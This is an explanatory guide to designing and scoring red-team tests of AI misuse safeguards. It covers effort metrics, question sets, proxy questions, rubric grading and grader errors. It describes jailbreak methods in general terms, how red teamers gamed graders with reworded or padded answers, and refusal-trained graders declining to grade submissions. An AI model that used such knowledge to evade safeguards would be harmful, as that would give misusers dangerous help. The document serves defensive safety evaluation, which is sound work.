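# How to Score Red Teams That Test an AI System's Misuse Safeguards

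## What a red team test of misuse safeguards measures

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate models, read the user's messages and the model's replies and block those that look harmful. Developers also ban accounts that keep sending such messages. To test these measures, a developer or a government institute recruits a red team, a group of people who are paid or otherwise rewarded for showing the developer that they can evade the safeguards. The red team tries to get forbidden answers out of the model, and the organisers score the answers it submits. The score depends on the safeguards, but also on the rules of the exercise, above all on whether red teamers know the right answers beforehand and whether they are penalised for wrong ones.

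Safeguards against misuse are needed only where a model can give dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had people without a scientific background write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. A developer that finds such abilities in its own model can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do damage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer in this position, which has to show with evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

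Governments also want that evidence but do not always have it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Anthropic released its model Fable to the public in 2026, officials had to improvise amid fears that users could get around the safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

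The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) is the closest thing to a common procedure. It has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, and plans regular reassessment. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards are sufficient. Red team tests are part of the third step, gathering evidence, along with automated attacks and runs on existing sets of prompts.

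### The parts of a test

The organisers first write target questions, which the red team must get the protected model to answer. If a question is too dangerous to show to the red team, the organisers use a less hazardous proxy. The protected model is the model with its safeguards running, though organisers may leave one safeguard out and measure it separately. Clymer and colleagues leave out account bans and measure them separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In their setup, the developer instead tells a red teamer when a ban would have happened and adds time to that person's record.

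Red teamers submit the relevant output they get from the model. A grader, often another language model, scores each submission against a rubric, a list of the points a full answer contains. The score means little without a comparison to the score of a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. The organisers also record how long each red teamer spends.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind that Anthropic ran. The company invited 405 people, and an estimated 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 per report for answers to ten target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an average helpful-only response. None of the 113 reports met that mark on all ten questions.

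Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate that participants in the same test spent 4,720 hours red teaming in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which they warn may have inflated it. The average for the 183 active participants is about 26 hours each. This is a better guide than the total to what a lone misuser would face, although it doesn't show how much time the most active participants spent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a report on a later system of the same design, describes a test with eight target questions and the same half-score pass mark. Red teamers in that test stated their own development time, so the hours from the two tests are not quite comparable.

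Organisers set several questions because a complicated misuse project needs many answers. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past the safeguards. Organisers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain, because it in effect gives its user the helpful-only model. Tests define "nearly all" differently. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that ranked the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic's organisers were looking for ten out of ten.

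### Effort as the quantity wanted

The red team test should give the developer an estimate of how much effort a novice actor would need to get usable answers. Clymer and colleagues define a novice actor as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 available. Such people are the main concern because the model could supply the expertise they lack.

Effort is a good unit because a misuser has to decide whether evading the safeguards is worth the effort. A developer can compare the hours a person would spend on evasion with the hours the answers would save. If evasion generally takes longer, the model offers that person no advantage. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that a measure of this kind is practical because a developer can base its release decision on it if it can set a threshold for a given level of risk.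 The full result is a curve for each red teamer that relates time spent on evasion to the number of target questions answered.

The red team stands in for the novice, but it can take less or more time than a novice would to find holes in the safeguards. Skilled red teamers find them sooner, so their hours are a lower bound on the novice's. Red teamers who are bored or own shares in the developer may not search very hard, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors who have a record of evading safeguards, earn a bonus for success and have no stake in the company.

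The AI Security Institute reports that its experts found universal jailbreaks for two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Recording only that both systems were jailbroken would have missed this difference in effort. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model may comply with a harmful request without giving usable information, because the answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to follow.

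Testers can also measure effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for the weakest of the four models. For the two strongest, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and put the likely cost of finding one this way above $14,000. These estimates apply to a low-effort attacker with one set of tools, and FAR.AI says an expert attacker could likely find many more ways past the safeguards.

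### Why the share of successful attacks is not enough

Research on jailbreaks more often reports an attack success rate, usually described as the share of attacks that succeed. This rate is easy to compute but may be a poor measure of strength, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. In one published comparison of two attack methods, one method had 392 sampled responses per question and the other had one. Their reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively, and the number of responses alone could explain much of that gap.

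Neither the 1% nor the 98% measures effort, which can differ greatly between two attackers with the same success rate per try. For example, an attacker whose software makes one try a second would get through 392 tries in under seven minutes, while one who loses an account after every fifth blocked message may never get that far.

The success rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of their red team's prompts against several versions of the model. With both classifiers running, 0.5% succeeded, but only about 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. They attribute that low figure to red teamers having changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Since about 84% of the prompts failed even without safeguards, the fair comparison is between 16% and 0.5%, which is still a large reduction.

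An average over questions also doesn't show which questions the attackers answered. In Anthropic's test, attackers answered the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. Someone who needs ten answers but can only ever get the same six can't finish their project, even with a 60% success rate.

The measured success rate also depends on the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. A grader that is right 80% of the time on each system can report success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other if it overcounts successes on the first and undercounts them on the second. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders and found that they use different definitions of success and different procedures, which makes results hard to compare across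 studies.

### What a wrong answer costs

Measuring effort solves the problem of units, but a harder problem is that red teamers get feedback sooner than misusers do. A red teamer gets the grader's verdict immediately, while a misuser has to act on an answer to learn that it is wrong.

Suppose a beginner at pottery wants the firing schedule for a difficult glaze from a model whose safeguards cover glazes. Each attempt to get an answer takes half an hour. The first four answers are plausible but wrong, and the fifth is right. A red teamer submits each answer to a grader as it comes, sees the score, and finishes after two and a half hours. The potter has no grader. She has to load and fire the kiln to test each answer, which takes two days, so the four wrong answers add eight days to the two and a half hours. If the project has ten such steps and she sees only the finished pot, she may not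 know which answer was wrong.

Time lost in this way is a setback, and for a novice it may well be the main one. Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts typically lack the expertise to check scientific claims for themselves. For most of Anthropic's test, red teamers could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed, which a real misuser would not be able to learn.

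A test is realistic if the tester's task resembles the real attacker's, and conservative if it errs towards making the safeguards look weaker than they are. For example, a thief opening a four-digit combination padlock has to try whole combinations, up to 10,000 of them, and learns nothing until the lock opens. A test on the same kind of lock is realistic. A test on a special copy that clicks at each correct digit is conservative, because the tester needs at most 40 tries, so the result overstates the risk of theft. Feedback from a grader helps a tester in much the same way as the click.

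Clymer and colleagues list three ways of setting up the red team's task, which differ in how they treat this problem:

- Blind, with penalties: red teamers do not know what the correct answer contains, and each wrong submission costs them heavily, as acting on a wrong answer would cost a misuser time.
- Blind, without penalties: red teamers do not know the correct answer but may submit as often as they like, up to a rate limit of one submission every five minutes.
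- Disclosed target: the organisers give red teamers the correct answer in advance, and the red teamers must get the model to produce it.

The list runs from the most realistic set-up to the most conservative. Any error at the conservative end overstates the danger, but Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burden companies with no gain in safety. A blind test stays realistic only while the red team does not know the answers. For their own safety case, Clymer and colleagues choose the blind set-up without penalties.

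## Choosing the questions the red team must get answered

A red team test measures how well the safeguards protect the target questions. If a misuser would need answers to different questions, the red team's hours are a poor guide to the effort that person would need. The organisers therefore have to decide who the misuser is and what that person wants to do before they write any questions. For the first step of its procedure, the AI Security Institute suggests rewriting a rule for users as a requirement on the safeguards. In the pottery example, the rule that users may not ask about glazes becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop a beginner with a home kiln from learning how to make a glaze.

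### From a path to harm to a list of questions

Even a clear requirement covers many possible projects, so Clymer and colleagues ask threat-model experts, who study how a given kind of harm could come about, to narrow it to a specific path to harm. The experts look at tests of what the model can do without safeguards and choose a path where the model could help. They can then split the path into stages and write questions for each.

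*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such stages. It is about uplift, the extra ability a model gives people beyond what other tools provide. Its chains for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons each have seven or eight stages, from choosing the weapon and target through acquiring materials to using the weapon. The nuclear chain, unlike the chemical one, includes crossing a border, so a question set written for one weapon can't simply be reused for another. The study's organisers give participants the weapon and target at the start, and a red team test that did the same would need no questions about choosing them.

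The questions also have to suit the would-be misuser's level of expertise. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group that will separate cases in which AI lowers the barrier for someone with little expertise from cases in which it extends what a capable person can do. A novice needs answers to elementary questions that an expert wouldn't ask, so experts writing the set can easily leave those questions out.

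Nobody can write a question for every route to harm. Clymer and colleagues settle for a covering subset, which has questions for every stage in the proportions that a malicious actor would need. Suppose the potter would ask ten questions: two about buying materials, five about mixing the glaze and three about firing it. Suppose also that the red team can get 90% of the answers about buying, 50% of those about mixing and 20% of those about firing. On a matched set it gets 4.9 answers out of ten on average. An author who finds buying questions easiest to write might produce six of them, three on mixing and one on firing, and the same red team would then get 7.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

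Clymer and colleagues suggest taking the proportions from experts and from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. This is a weak point in their safety case. They give only one item of evidence, expert assessment, that the question set is representative, compared with five that the red team is competent and motivated. A mistake in the question set would also affect every later number.

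Some kinds of harm have so many routes that even a covering subset isn't feasible. For these, Clymer and colleagues propose testing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If users can't get past the safeguards on these tasks, they probably can't on other tasks in the category. The developer has to support this inference with experiments or expert judgement.

A target question specifies the information red teamers must obtain but lets them word their own requests, because a misuser can often get the same information by asking for something that looks innocent. A question is therefore useless as a target if only its stated motive makes it sound harmful. For example, "Which glaze should I use to pass my vase off as my rival's?" is an ordinary question about matching a colour once the motive is removed.

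*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full report on its ranking, describes how the researchers screened out such questions. They defined 30 subdomains across five areas of weapons and cyber harm and had a jailbroken model propose 15 requests for each, 450 in all. After several rounds of rewriting and rating by other models, the researchers picked six per subdomain. Two outside experts then rated each of the 180 requests on whether it made technical sense, whether it served harm beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound harmless without changing its content. Requests that failed on any count went back for revision. The experts still disagreed in part about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap most.

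Timm and colleagues gave every subdomain the same number of requests. That is reasonable for comparing models across a broad area, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of questions in any one person's project. A developer who wants to estimate how long a novice would need should use proportions that match that mix.

### Stand-ins for questions too dangerous to share

A list of target questions can be dangerous even without the answers, because it can show readers which steps matter. Red teamers who succeed will also have the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, proposes three tiers of disclosure because even reports about biological evaluations can draw attention to ways of misusing AI.

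Organisers can use proxy questions to avoid handing out dangerous ones. In Anthropic's test, Sharma and colleagues used questions they considered safe to hand out. They also recommend questions that malicious actors would need answered to gain uplift. These aims conflict because questions closer to what a misuser needs are riskier to give to hundreds of people.

A developer that uses a proxy has to justify the substitution. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as one example, that the developer could show that it trained its safeguards to refuse requests on the proxy as thoroughly as requests on the original path. If it trained them harder on the proxy, red teamers would meet more resistance than a misuser would, and the test would overstate the barrier. If it trained them less on the proxy, the test would understate the barrier, which is the safer error.

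Safeguards trained equally on the proxy and the real question may still block one more often than the other, for instance if the proxy is closer to legitimate work. The developer could check this by having a few trusted staff make the same attempts on both questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attempts succeed on the proxy and 20% on the real question. If attempts are independent and take half an hour each, a success takes an average of 20 attempts (10 hours) on the proxy but five (2.5 hours) on the real question. The proxy would make the safeguards look four times as strong as they are. Red teamers may also be able to look up a proxy's answer, which spoils a blind test.

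Research on validating proxies is at an early stage. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a method for uplift studies. Researchers would describe each task by 18 features, such as the expertise and tools it requires, and compute a similarity S between each proxy and its target. They would then measure uplift on both tasks for many pairs and check whether the results correlate. From these data they could estimate the probability that a proxy is valid:

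P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × S))

In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, S is 0.78, which gives an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. But they assumed the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration. With those values, even a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid, so the 88% is not evidence that any actual proxy is valid. They also use two different standards for validity. One is an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy predicts about a quarter of the variation in the target, and the other is a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%.

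A harder problem is that the method requires measurements on the dangerous tasks, and researchers use proxies to avoid taking those measurements. Vaccaro and colleagues would start by checking whether a proxy predicts results on other tasks similar to it. For safeguards, the useful comparison would be how many hours a red team takes to evade them on a proxy question and on the real one, but nobody appears to have published this.

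### Keeping the questions from the safeguard team

Clymer and colleagues want the organisers to keep the safeguards' developers from seeing the test questions or the process for generating them. Otherwise the developers may fit the safeguards to the test, even unintentionally. Suppose they learn that the test asks for the firing schedule of one red glaze, and train the classifiers on hundreds of versions of that request. The red team then needs 20 hours to get the schedule, but a potter who asks for a blue glaze's schedule, a request the classifiers have never seen, gets it in four. The test would then overstate the barrier fivefold. The process has to stay secret too because the developers could use it to generate near copies of the questions.

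To justify a proxy, a developer needs evidence that the safeguard team trained equally on the proxy and the real question. The team can do this without seeing either question by working from topics. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden categories, which a language model turns into training examples. The team can add the proxy's topic, such as glazes, to a list like this without seeing any target question. Someone outside the team who knows both sets of questions can then check that the list covers them equally.

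Holding out attack techniques is a different precaution from holding out questions. In a later automated test, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had left out of the training data. The results show how the classifiers cope with unfamiliar attacks but not with unfamiliar questions, because all the attempts targeted the same ten questions.

Clymer and colleagues allow one exception to the ban on learning from the test. A developer would normally retrain its safeguards on jailbreaks it discovers after release, so the test includes this retraining. If this puts any target questions into the training data, the organisers need new ones for the next round.

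### How two questions can change the result

Some answers seem much harder to extract than others on the same subject. In Anthropic's test, the hardest question had 4 successful reports and the easiest had over 30. These counts measure difficulty only roughly, because they also depend on how many red teamers tried each question.

An invented example shows how much this spread matters. Twenty red teamers try to get six answers about a glaze, and anyone who gets a harder answer also gets all the easier ones. Eighteen learn which clay to use, 16 where to buy the ingredients, 12 how finely to grind them, 10 how thickly to apply the glaze, 6 the proportions of the mix and 2 the firing schedule. The organisers then swap two questions and change nothing else.

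| Question set | Average answers per red teamer (out of 6) | Red teamers with all 6 answers (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Original six | 3.2 | 2 |
| Easier questions in place of mix and firing (16 and 17 succeed) | 4.45 | 10 |
| Harder questions in place of clay and ingredients (3 and 0 succeed) | 1.65 | 0 |

Depending on which questions they require, the organisers could report that a tenth of the red team got every answer, or half of it, or nobody. The right set contains the questions the potter needs answered. If a library book has the firing schedule, that question should not decide the result, because blocking the answer in the model gains little. But if she can't find the schedule anywhere else and the pot fails without it, dropping the question would leave the main barrier out of the score.

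A developer that writes its own questions benefits if nobody gets every answer, and a single impossible question guarantees that result. Reporting the successes for each question, as Sharma and colleagues did, makes such a question visible. A lower pass mark also helps. Timm and colleagues set theirs at three-quarters for a universal jailbreak, partly so that a few doubtful requests can't decide the outcome. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, and the question set seems an obvious place to involve them.

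### Open benchmarks and restricted sets

An open benchmark is a published set of questions that anyone can run. Developers who use one don't have to write their own questions, and their results can be compared. GovAI wants developers to report their results on shared benchmarks separately for each category of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless requests.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 prompts on weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart to check whether a model refuses too much. Each also has its own rubric of four to seven yes/no questions. To write a separate rubric for each prompt, the writer has to decide what information would help a misuser beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. Making that decision is useful when writing target questions too.

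FORTRESS doesn't validate proxies, however, because Knight and colleagues used only unclassified information and did not compare their prompts with more sensitive ones. Their prompts already contain the attack, so a model's score shows whether fixed attacks work, not how long a person would need to find a new one. They developed the prompts by probing existing models, so the set could be unfair to those models. They tried to limit this by dividing the probing roughly evenly among models from four large developers and a group of others. Only 30 of the 500 prompts concern biology, which is few for drawing a conclusion about biology alone.

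Publishing questions also makes it hard to keep them out of model development. *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* is a public multiple-choice test with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), it is used both to measure hazardous knowledge and to develop methods for removing that knowledge from models. A low score could therefore mean that a developer removed what the benchmark covers and left closely related knowledge in place. Knight and colleagues keep a private set of prompts to guard against this kind of contamination.

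But outsiders can't judge questions they can't see. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covers tests of capability rather than safeguards, finds that models quickly reach top scores on public benchmarks and that little is known about the quality of most other evaluations. A restricted set of target questions has the same drawback, because readers have to trust the developer on the stages and proportions.

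Without releasing the questions, developers can publish the number of questions per stage, the source of the proportions, the qualifications of the question writers and the success count for each question. Similarly, NTI's working group will compare published threat models and terms, but its members will not exchange benchmark content. An outside institute could run one secret set of questions against several developers' models, which would allow comparison without letting any developer train on the questions. The institute would have to replace questions as red teamers became familiar with them, and show that the new ones were about as hard.

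## Grading what the red team submits

Target questions call for answers in prose, and a good answer can be worded in many ways. The organisers therefore need a rule for deciding whether each answer the red teamers obtain passes or fails. Sharma and colleagues published their grading procedure in detail, including the instructions they gave the language models that graded the answers.

### From sample answers to a pass mark

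The organisers first put the undisguised target question to the helpful-only model and collect five answers. A language model then lists the key points in each answer, typically between 8 and 18. Each point is a group of phrases that serve the same purpose, and a submission can earn the point with any one of them. In the pottery example, a submission could earn the point for slow cooling by giving a rate in degrees per hour or by telling the potter to leave the kiln shut overnight.

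Sharma and colleagues tell the model to leave words that appear in the question off the list, because a red teamer could otherwise score by repeating the question. The list also omits words that a refusal might contain and, in most cases, common knowledge and routine safety advice.

A language model then merges the five lists into one rubric. It keeps the points that most of the answers share and usually drops those found in only one or two. This removes an error that the helpful-only model made once, but not one it makes every time. Most helpful-only answers cover only about two-thirds of the rubric, and the share varies with how open-ended the question is and how confident the model is. The average number of points that the helpful-only answers cover, which Sharma and colleagues call α, is the baseline for judging submissions.

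Submissions may be in another language or in code. A language model therefore reads the prompt that produced the output and writes instructions for turning the output back into plain English. A second model call applies those instructions and must not add, correct or omit anything, because correcting an error would give the red teamer credit for information that the protected model never provided. In the bounty programme, Anthropic's paid test with ten questions, red teamers also submitted their own decoded versions.

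The grader marks each point in the rubric as present or absent. Synonyms count, and a submission that mentions the same point three times earns it once. In the automated tests that Sharma and colleagues ran later, another model used the question, the submission and the score to check whether the submission answered the question. They found that this step reduced the number of harmless answers that the grader marked as harmful. They did not use it in the bounty programme.

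The two tests also had different pass marks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

- Bounty programme: ⌈α / 2⌉ points
- Automated tests: ⌈α / 4⌉ points, but never fewer than 2

Take an invented example in which the rubric for a glaze's firing schedule has 12 points. The five helpful-only answers cover 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 of them, so α is 8, and a red teamer's answer covers 5. The table also includes a stricter threshold from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose organisers paid a small bonus for each "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the baseline's detail.

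| Standard | Points needed | Result for a submission with 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests (a quarter of the baseline, at least 2) | 2 | Pass, if the final check agrees |
| Bounty programme (half of the baseline) | 4 | Pass |
| Strong pass (75% of the baseline) | 6 | Fail |
| Detail equal to the baseline | 8 | Fail |

Half of the baseline is four points here rather than six because the baseline is the helpful-only model's score, not the full rubric total. The minimum of two points matters only when the baseline is low. If α is 3, for example, a quarter of it rounds up to one point, which a submission could easily earn by coincidence.

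The results of the bounty programme depended heavily on how much detail an answer needed to pass. When answers needed half the detail of the baseline, Sharma and colleagues counted nine reports that answered more than six of the ten questions. When answers needed as much detail as the baseline, no report answered more than five. The stricter figure probably understates what the red team could have obtained, because the organisers paid out at half the detail and gave red teamers no reason to go on. The bonus for strong passes partly remedied this.

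The organisers also have to confirm that a submission came from the protected model. In the bounty programme, red teamers supplied the identifiers of their messages. If a report passed grading on at least two questions, the organisers retrieved the original exchange and graded it again. They set aside 28 of the 113 reports, mostly because the reports were not applicable or were about the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85.

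### How submissions earned points without useful answers

Sharma and colleagues read the most successful reports and concluded that red teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the safeguards. Some had reworded the question into a harmless one whose answer shares vocabulary with the dangerous answer. Others had obtained outputs that touched on many rubric points only because they were very long.

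A pottery version of the rewording would be to ask how potters fire ceramics in general. The answer would mention holding times, cooling rates and kiln atmosphere, and might earn five points out of 12 without telling anyone how to fire this glaze. Length works by simple probability. Suppose each page of general talk about kilns has a 5% chance of touching any given rubric point. Ten such pages have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of touching it, which comes to 4.8 points out of 12 on average. That is enough to pass at half the baseline. (The 5% is invented.)

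One submission that passed consisted of four outputs joined together, two of which matched nothing in the rubric. Another scored 8 out of 12, although its prompt never named the dangerous material. A helpful-only answer to the same question scored 10. Sharma and colleagues reviewed both submissions by hand and judged them less useful to a misuser than a helpful-only answer.

Under the grader's instructions, a key phrase counts even if most of the text around it is irrelevant. This is sensible when a red teamer has hidden a real answer inside a story, since a misuser could extract it. But a grader that follows this rule will also give points to padding.

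A valid score rises and falls with the thing it is supposed to measure, but here the score could rise while the danger stayed the same. This doesn't weaken the main result. No report passed on all ten questions even with this help, and stricter grading could only have strengthened that finding. The counts for individual questions are less trustworthy, because some of the passes probably didn't reflect a real increase in danger.

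Rewarding wordy answers can also make the safeguards look stronger than they are, and this error is easier to miss. Red teamers who can earn money with such answers have less reason to look for a real flaw in the safeguards. Their hours still count toward the total, which a developer may then cite as evidence of strength. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that attackers target the weakest component of a system, which in this test appeared to be the evaluation.

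Organisers could look for the problem before the test starts by grading harmless text, such as a chapter from a ceramics textbook, against each rubric. If the chapter earns four points and the pass mark is four, the rubric doesn't separate dangerous answers from general knowledge. Organisers could then remove the points the chapter earned from the rubric or raise the pass mark. The final check that Sharma and colleagues added to their automated tests addresses the same weakness, and a human reader can do this check when only a few dozen submissions pass.

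### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can also fail without anyone exploiting it. In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. When Anthropic reviewed the records afterwards, it found that the automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for question 4 (Anthropic, 2025, in a blog post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model with refusal training can make a poor grader because it may refuse to grade the very texts it should mark as harmful.

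About 1% of the submissions for question 4 that the grader refused would have passed if Anthropic had graded them with a helpful-only model and extra decoding, or roughly one in a thousand of all submissions for that question. Across all the questions, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. These errors did little harm because most users who met a refusal ran the grader again. In a test where each submission costs the red teamer something, the organisers would have to regrade refused submissions at no charge. Even a rare error can matter when few people succeed. Only four participants passed all eight questions, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of two more who had passed the seventh but not the eighth.

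The 0.26% measures consistency between the grader and a repaired version of itself. Both versions could misgrade the same padded answer, so finding out how often a grader is wrong requires comparing its grades with those people give.

Some early studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model's reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that the automated graders then in use greatly overstated success compared with human judges. The paper introduced a grader, StrongREJECT, that scores both the model's willingness to answer and the usefulness of its answer.

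Later work suggests breaking the judgement into parts helps. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares StrongREJECT and five other graders with human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate grader, JADES, splits each question into weighted sub-questions and scores each one, much as a rubric does. StrongREJECT came second. Two graders that ask a language model for a single verdict did noticeably worse, and about a third of the passes one of them gave on the harder set were false. One set came from JADES's own developers, which might have favoured it, but JADES also came first on the other, which came from a rival grader's developers. Both sets are small, with 730 responses in total.

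On the harder set, JADES passed 3.9% of the responses that people had marked as failures. Even a rate this low can make most passes false when genuine successes are rare, as they are in a red team test. In an invented example, a red team makes 1,000 submissions, of which 20 really answer the question, and the grader passes all 20. It also passes 3.9% of the other 980, or about 38, so nearly two-thirds of the passes are false. Organisers can correct this with little work by having an expert read all 58 passes. Finding the successes that a grader missed takes more work, because they are scattered among hundreds of failures. The practical way to estimate how many there are is to check a random sample of the failures.

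*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies that one automated grader had judged harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The selection leaves out obvious failures, so these graders would do better on everything a red team submits. But a test's result depends on the replies that look like successes. All four graders were specialised models that gave general verdicts on harm, so the finding may not apply to a large current model with a rubric for each question.

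The same researchers found that grader errors inflate the reported success of some automated attacks. An attack that generates thousands of replies and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to select replies that the grader wrongly scored high. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of reported successes that people confirm. If the reported success rate is 40% and people confirm 60% of those successes, the corrected rate is 24%. This correction doesn't account for successes that the grader missed.

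Grading errors can reverse a comparison between two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite published results for one attack on two versions of Claude. A grader that applied fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model grader gave rates of 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look less safe than Sonnet. A developer that changes its grader between two tests therefore has to regrade the old submissions before comparing the results.

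### What a rubric leaves out

A grader could apply a rubric perfectly and still pass a useless answer if every point counts the same, as in the procedure of Sharma and colleagues. For example, an answer about firing a glaze could earn enough points to pass by covering the glaze's thickness, the kiln's shelves and the cooling rate, but leave out the one temperature the potter needs. Weighting the points, as JADES does, would help if an expert set the weights.

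The rubric also contains the helpful-only model's mistakes. If all five sample answers give a firing temperature that is 100 degrees too low, the merged rubric will too. A submission with the same mistake earns the point, and a submission with the right temperature loses it. Crediting the mistake overstates the danger, because the potter's glaze would fail. A rubric can also understate the danger if it omits a step that the helpful-only model never mentions but an expert would consider essential. Organisers can have experts check the rubric, as they would check the questions.

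Usability is harder to measure. A novice needs the steps in the right order and in words they can follow, but Sharma and colleagues' instructions tell the grader to mark key phrases as present even when the answer makes no logical sense, and to note the incoherence only in its explanation. Sharma and colleagues say that in their grading, harmless knowledge was hard to tell apart from information someone could act on, and that this could have produced errors in both directions.

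Because the pass mark depends on the helpful-only model, it also rises when that model improves. Suppose the pass mark is half the baseline, and the baseline was 4 points for last year's model and is 8 for this year's, on the same rubric. An answer with 3 points would have passed last year, when the mark was 2, but fails this year, when the mark is 4. The new model would seem better protected even though it gave away the same information. Organisers who want to compare models also need a fixed mark, based on what a misuser would have to know.

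Researchers have studied accuracy more than the other omissions, because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that judging a dangerous answer takes expertise, and that it is unclear whether language models have enough to grade one. They avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, got past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers.

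They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions that it did not refuse:

Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusal training

A model that normally gets 90% of the questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken has a tax of 50%. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax varied widely among techniques that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Some barely lowered the model's accuracy, while the worst cut its accuracy in mathematics by 92%. They also tested a model's own refusal training by rewriting arithmetic problems to be about bombs. To make sure rewriting had not made the problems harder, they also rewrote them to be about things like unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

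If this loss were large and dependable, many answers that pass a rubric would be wrong, and the loss would be a further safeguard that rubrics don't measure. But it seems to be shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time lost 7.7%. The strongest attack they tried reduced Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. They recommend that developers not count on the loss when arguing that a model is safe.

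Their benchmarks were all multiple-choice tests, on which a model can do well without writing usable instructions. Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall, and in a preliminary trial on a task with many steps the average loss was 40%. The size of the loss therefore depends on the model, the attack and the task, and organisers would do better to measure it than to assume it. They can do this by running each jailbreak that passes on difficult, harmless questions with known answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports this test for two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Reporting a figure like these next to the rubric score gives readers some idea of how many of the passing answers are likely to be right.

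### From single answers to the whole set

After grading every answer, the organisers have to decide what counts as success on the whole set of questions. They could require a red teamer to get answers to all or most of the questions with a single strategy. They could also keep a running count of the questions each red teamer gets answers to, whatever mix of strategies that person uses.

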